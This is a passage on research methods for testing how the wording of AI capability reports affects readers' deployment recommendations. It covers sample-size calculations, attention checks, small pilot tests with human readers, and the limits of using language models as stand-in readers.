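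The evaluator shouldn't drop readers who fail the comprehension question from the main analysis. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a version of Hou, Hao and colleagues' (2026) paper on human-sounding wording, describes a reading test that people had to pass before their answers counted. Of the 200 people who read about language models in human terms, 25 failed, compared with 38 of the 200 who read the plainer version. The difference could be due to chance, but if wording affects who passes, the people who remain in each group are no longer comparable. Hou and colleagues included articles about catastrophic risks to check that the experiment could detect a change of opinion. The two stated levels of harm serve a similar purpose here. If readers recommend Model A equally often at both levels, they may not be paying enough attention for the test to detect an effect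 of wording.

Real agencies rarely agree on exactly how harmful each mistake is, so a manager could object that this is an arithmetic puzzle. The evaluator could instead ask readers, before they see any results, how many wrongful approvals they consider as bad as one wrongful refusal. Readers who give a number above about 1.67 should keep the caseworkers, and those who give a lower number should choose Model A. This method uses readers' own values, though some readers may never have thought about the question and will give an answer they don't really hold.

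### How many readers it takes

The number of readers depends mostly on how small an effect the evaluator wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of readers who recommend deployment after each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference to 5% if the wording has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

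For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 readers per version. For a fall from 55% to 50%, it gives about 1,560. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

By this standard, the RiskRAG study was far too small to measure changes in readers' choices. It had 38 developers, but detecting a difference between 82% and 76% would have taken about 720 people per group if separate groups had read each kind of report.

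Testing two cases requires more readers. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% separately in each case takes four groups of 385, or 1,540 readers. Showing that the wording changes recommendations by 10 points more in one case than in the other could take about 3,100. Comparing the versions by their share of right decisions across both cases needs fewer readers. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 353 per version, half in each case, or about 706 in total.

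Testing more wordings also requires more readers. If the evaluator compares three new openings with the original, there are three chances of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the comparisons, which raises the number of readers needed per version from 385 to about 513.

The cost is manageable with online volunteers. Bogucka and colleagues paid about $12 an hour, so a ten-minute test with 1,540 readers would cost about $3,080, plus the recruitment site's fees. But online volunteers aren't benefits managers, and few evaluators could recruit 1,540 benefits managers. Government institutes are better placed to try. If the ten members of the international evaluation network each recruited 154 officials, they could run the test once and share the results with everyone who writes these reports.

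### Checks for authors who can't run a trial

Most authors won't have hundreds of readers to test a draft on, but they can still learn something from ten. Nobody appears to have tested the checks below on capability reports. They are worth trying because they take little effort and could reveal an obvious misreading.

The author can give the summary to people who did not work on the evaluation, take it away after a minute, and ask them to write down what the test found, what the report recommends and what it leaves unanswered. If one reader in five would make a particular mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten readers will make it, and a 67% chance with five readers.

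If none of ten test readers makes the mistake, the wording may still mislead about a quarter of all readers. Ten readers per version are also too few to choose between two wordings. If seven recommended deployment after reading one version and two did after reading the other, the difference could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

The author can also test whether readers consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The author tells half of them that the two kinds are equally harmful and the other half that a wrongful refusal is ten times worse. If nearly everyone makes the same recommendation, the report probably isn't helping them take the harms into account. The author can then ask which sentence they relied on most, and rewrite the headline if that was it.

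It helps to choose readers who resemble the people who will act on the report. A colleague who evaluates models will fill in missing details from memory, but a caseworker or board member is more likely to get stuck where the agency's managers would. It also helps to ask the evaluator's press officer, whose misunderstandings could end up in the press release.

### Language models as stand-in readers

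An evaluator could also ask a language model to play a benefits manager and recommend a decision based on the draft. This takes minutes and costs very little, so the evaluator can try dozens of wordings. It is a reasonable way to find ambiguous sentences. If several models misstate the number of wrongful refusals, the author should recheck the sentence that reports it, especially as some officials will ask a chatbot to summarise the report.

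The models' recommendations are much weaker evidence of what people would do. The effect of gain and loss wording varied widely among the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, so an evaluator who used one of them in place of human readers could conclude that wording matters a little or a great deal, depending on the model.

Running the same model 385 times gives a precise estimate of how that model responds, but it doesn't replace 385 independent readers with different jobs, values and experience. Prompting the model to answer as a different manager each time adds variety, but the model generates those differences itself. Its training data may also include famous framing experiments, and it may repeat their results whether or not real managers would behave that way.

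To check whether a model can stand in for readers, the evaluator can give the same drafts to the model and to a group of people, then see whether the wording shifts both sets of recommendations in the same direction and by similar amounts. A model that recommends deployment as often as people do could still respond to the wording in the opposite direction. A match on one report is weak evidence, because the model might fail on the next report or after its developer updates it. Until somebody has made this comparison for many capability reports, an evaluator with only a few hours is better off using a model to find confusing sentences and asking ten people what they would recommend.
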